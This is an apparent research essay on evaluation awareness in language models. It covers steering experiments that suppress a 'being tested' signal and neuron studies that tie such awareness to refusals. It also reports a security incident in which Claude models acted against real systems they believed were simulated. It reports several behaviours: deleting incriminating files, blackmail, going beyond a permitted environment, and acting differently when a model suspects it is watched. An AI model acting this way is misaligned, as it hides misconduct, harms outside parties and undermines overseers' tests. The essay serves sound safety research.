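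In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has been passing its company's techniques to students, and a gap in the logs would let it delete the incriminating files unnoticed. Without steering, the model refused to delete them and promised to be open about what had happened, and it never mentioned a test. When Anthropic suppressed the direction in the model's activations that represents being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that an unstated awareness of being tested was affecting its behavior. But the model didn't reason about the deletion, and Anthropic concedes that steering may just have impaired its reasoning.

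The four features matter less without steering. Anthropic ran each of the 100 temptations ten times on an earlier version of the model. Among the runs in which the model didn't mention a test, the activity of these features was only slightly better than chance at predicting which runs would be harmful.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, reports a weaker effect. Anthropic had removed staged temptations from this model's training. Steering still reduced its remarks about testing, but harmful behavior rose only slightly and in a few settings. Steering with random features had a similar but smaller effect in long simulated conversations, and sometimes an equally large effect on some other tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, steering made that model more willing to help people misuse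 it but had limited effects on deception and self-preservation.

The most recent of these checks is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June. The model remarked on being tested in about 6 percent of simulated conversations, mostly the most extreme ones. Anthropic describes this rate as a substantial increase over earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused or objected on such grounds in about 13 percent, but the scenarios and the counting differed, so the figures aren't comparable. Anthropic says evaluation awareness has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For Claude Sonnet 5, it ran a lightweight check that measured awareness without suppressing it, so the evidence for modest effects is thinner than for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

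In Anthropic's check, scenarios were more convincing when they were built from real work sessions. Anthropic used probes on the model's activations, and separately asked the model how likely each conversation was to be a test. Both methods easily separated fully invented conversations from real ones. The probes couldn't distinguish scenarios built from real sessions from the sessions themselves, although the model's own ratings could to some extent. Nobody has comparable real material for building a paper dated 2045.

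### Whether steering removes only the suspicion

A direction in a model's activations that represents "this is a test" could also represent something else that keeps the model from misbehaving. Anthropic considered this possibility for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and thought it unlikely, partly because the sentence pairs it used to find the direction don't mention good or bad behavior.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons, the smallest units in a model, that were unusually active or inactive while a model was writing that it was being tested. Fixing 5,000 of these neurons at their usual values nearly eliminated such remarks, which had appeared in 13 to 52 percent of runs. In QwQ-32B, this intervention also made refusals of harmful requests rarer, even in runs that contained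 no such remark. Losing the remarks explained only 4 to 10 percent of the drop in refusals.

The researchers then repeated the experiment but kept the part of the neurons' output that pushes toward refusal. The remarks stayed suppressed, and about half of the lost refusals came back, so the same neurons contribute both to remarks about being tested and to refusals. Only 3 of the 147 sentences used to find these neurons contained refusal wording, so the absence of moral language in Anthropic's sentence pairs isn't much reassurance that its experiment avoided the same problem. The comparison with random features isn't much reassurance either, because random features would rarely affect refusal.

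This finding comes from a different model and method, so it doesn't show how much of Anthropic's 8–9 percent has the same cause. But I would treat that figure as an upper estimate of the effect of suspicion alone.

The suspicion was also correct, because every scenario in these experiments was staged. Anthropic notes that a human reader would have found many of them odd too. Steering therefore shows how a model behaves after researchers have made it worse at recognizing a fake, which a developer needs to know to predict behavior in real use. However, a model that took the Alzheimer's abstract seriously would be wrong about it.

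### When the model called a real situation simulated

Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake to Gemini 3, which refused to believe the date, and the consequences were worse. In security exercises in 2026, several Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected, and they acted against real outside systems. Anthropic first reported that the models had apparently believed everything was simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own statements.

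During one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1 percent that way. It could recognize the evidence, but its existing belief that it was in a simulation shaped how it interpreted each new piece.

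Anthropic also replayed the incident from a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and edited the evidence. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the system might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went beyond its permitted environment stayed at about 45 percent. The model abandoned its original plan in every replay only when a line stated outright that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22 percent of replays.

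In the blackmail runs, by contrast, the model's statements did correlate with its actions, and it blackmailed less often when it used the word "evaluation". In Anthropic's simulated replicas of the security incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed the opposite pattern. They took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, and only after stating that the environment was simulated.

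This makes sense if a model's behavior depends on the purpose it assigns to an invented situation. An office scenario with a tempting secret looks like an ethics test, which the model passes by behaving well. In a hacking exercise, a simulated target means that nobody gets hurt. A third possibility is that the model treats the situation as a story. An affair, a deadline and a machine about to be switched off would fit the plot of a thriller, where blackmail is the obvious next event. A model that took the emails for fiction might well blackmail the executive more often than one that took them for real.

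The features Anthropic identified don't separate these possibilities cleanly. Suppressing directions for fantasy and fiction also reduced remarks about testing. In Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for fraud and deception became active when users harmlessly asked the model to play a human character. Researchers use labels such as "fictional content" to summarize where a feature is active, so a label doesn't show that the model has read the text as a story.

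### From an assistant's choices to a base model's paper

Base models partly distinguish tests from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, derived a direction in the models' activations from sentence pairs such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then checked whether it separated benchmark questions from real chat messages. It did so to some degree in six assistant models. The separation was already present, though weaker, in the base versions of the two Olmo 3 models, and it sharpened after the first round of assistant training. Benchmark questions also differ from chat messages in style and subject, so the separation may partly reflect those differences.

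Stated awareness was rarer still in the base models, where a grading model found signs of it in under 1 percent of outputs, compared with 3 to 4 percent after the first round of assistant training. Feng and colleagues saw a further rise in a later Olmo 3 model after reinforcement learning. Much of the tendency to announce a test therefore seems to come from training after the base model is finished, so a base model given the Alzheimer's abstract would be less likely to announce one.

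Claude Opus 4.5 is a closer comparison, because Anthropic also had it write text other than the assistant's reply. Given a transcript of one of the staged scenarios, the model sometimes wrote "this is a test" as the user's next message, and in rare cases it wrote instructions for grading the transcript. Its inference about the scenario changed what kind of text it wrote next, as it would for a base model. However, Claude Opus 4.5 is still an assistant model, and transcripts of AI systems being tested are now a much more familiar kind of document than papers from the future.

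Noticing a test may simply make an assistant's learned rules of conduct more prominent, as Anthropic suspects. A base model hasn't learned such rules, so suspicion would only change the kind of text it continues. The steering results support the claim that an internal signal of fakeness can change a model's output, but they don't show in which direction it would change a paper written by a base model.

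A direct test would suppress the "fake or suspicious content" feature in a base model while it continues the abstract, and compare the results with those from suppressing random features. Nobody appears to have published such a test. If suppression worked, the model might write a methods section instead of a joke, but its medical knowledge probably wouldn't improve. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.5 on a test of practical biology, the scores didn't change significantly. Those questions have known answers and contain nothing implausible, so they give a model little reason for suspicion.
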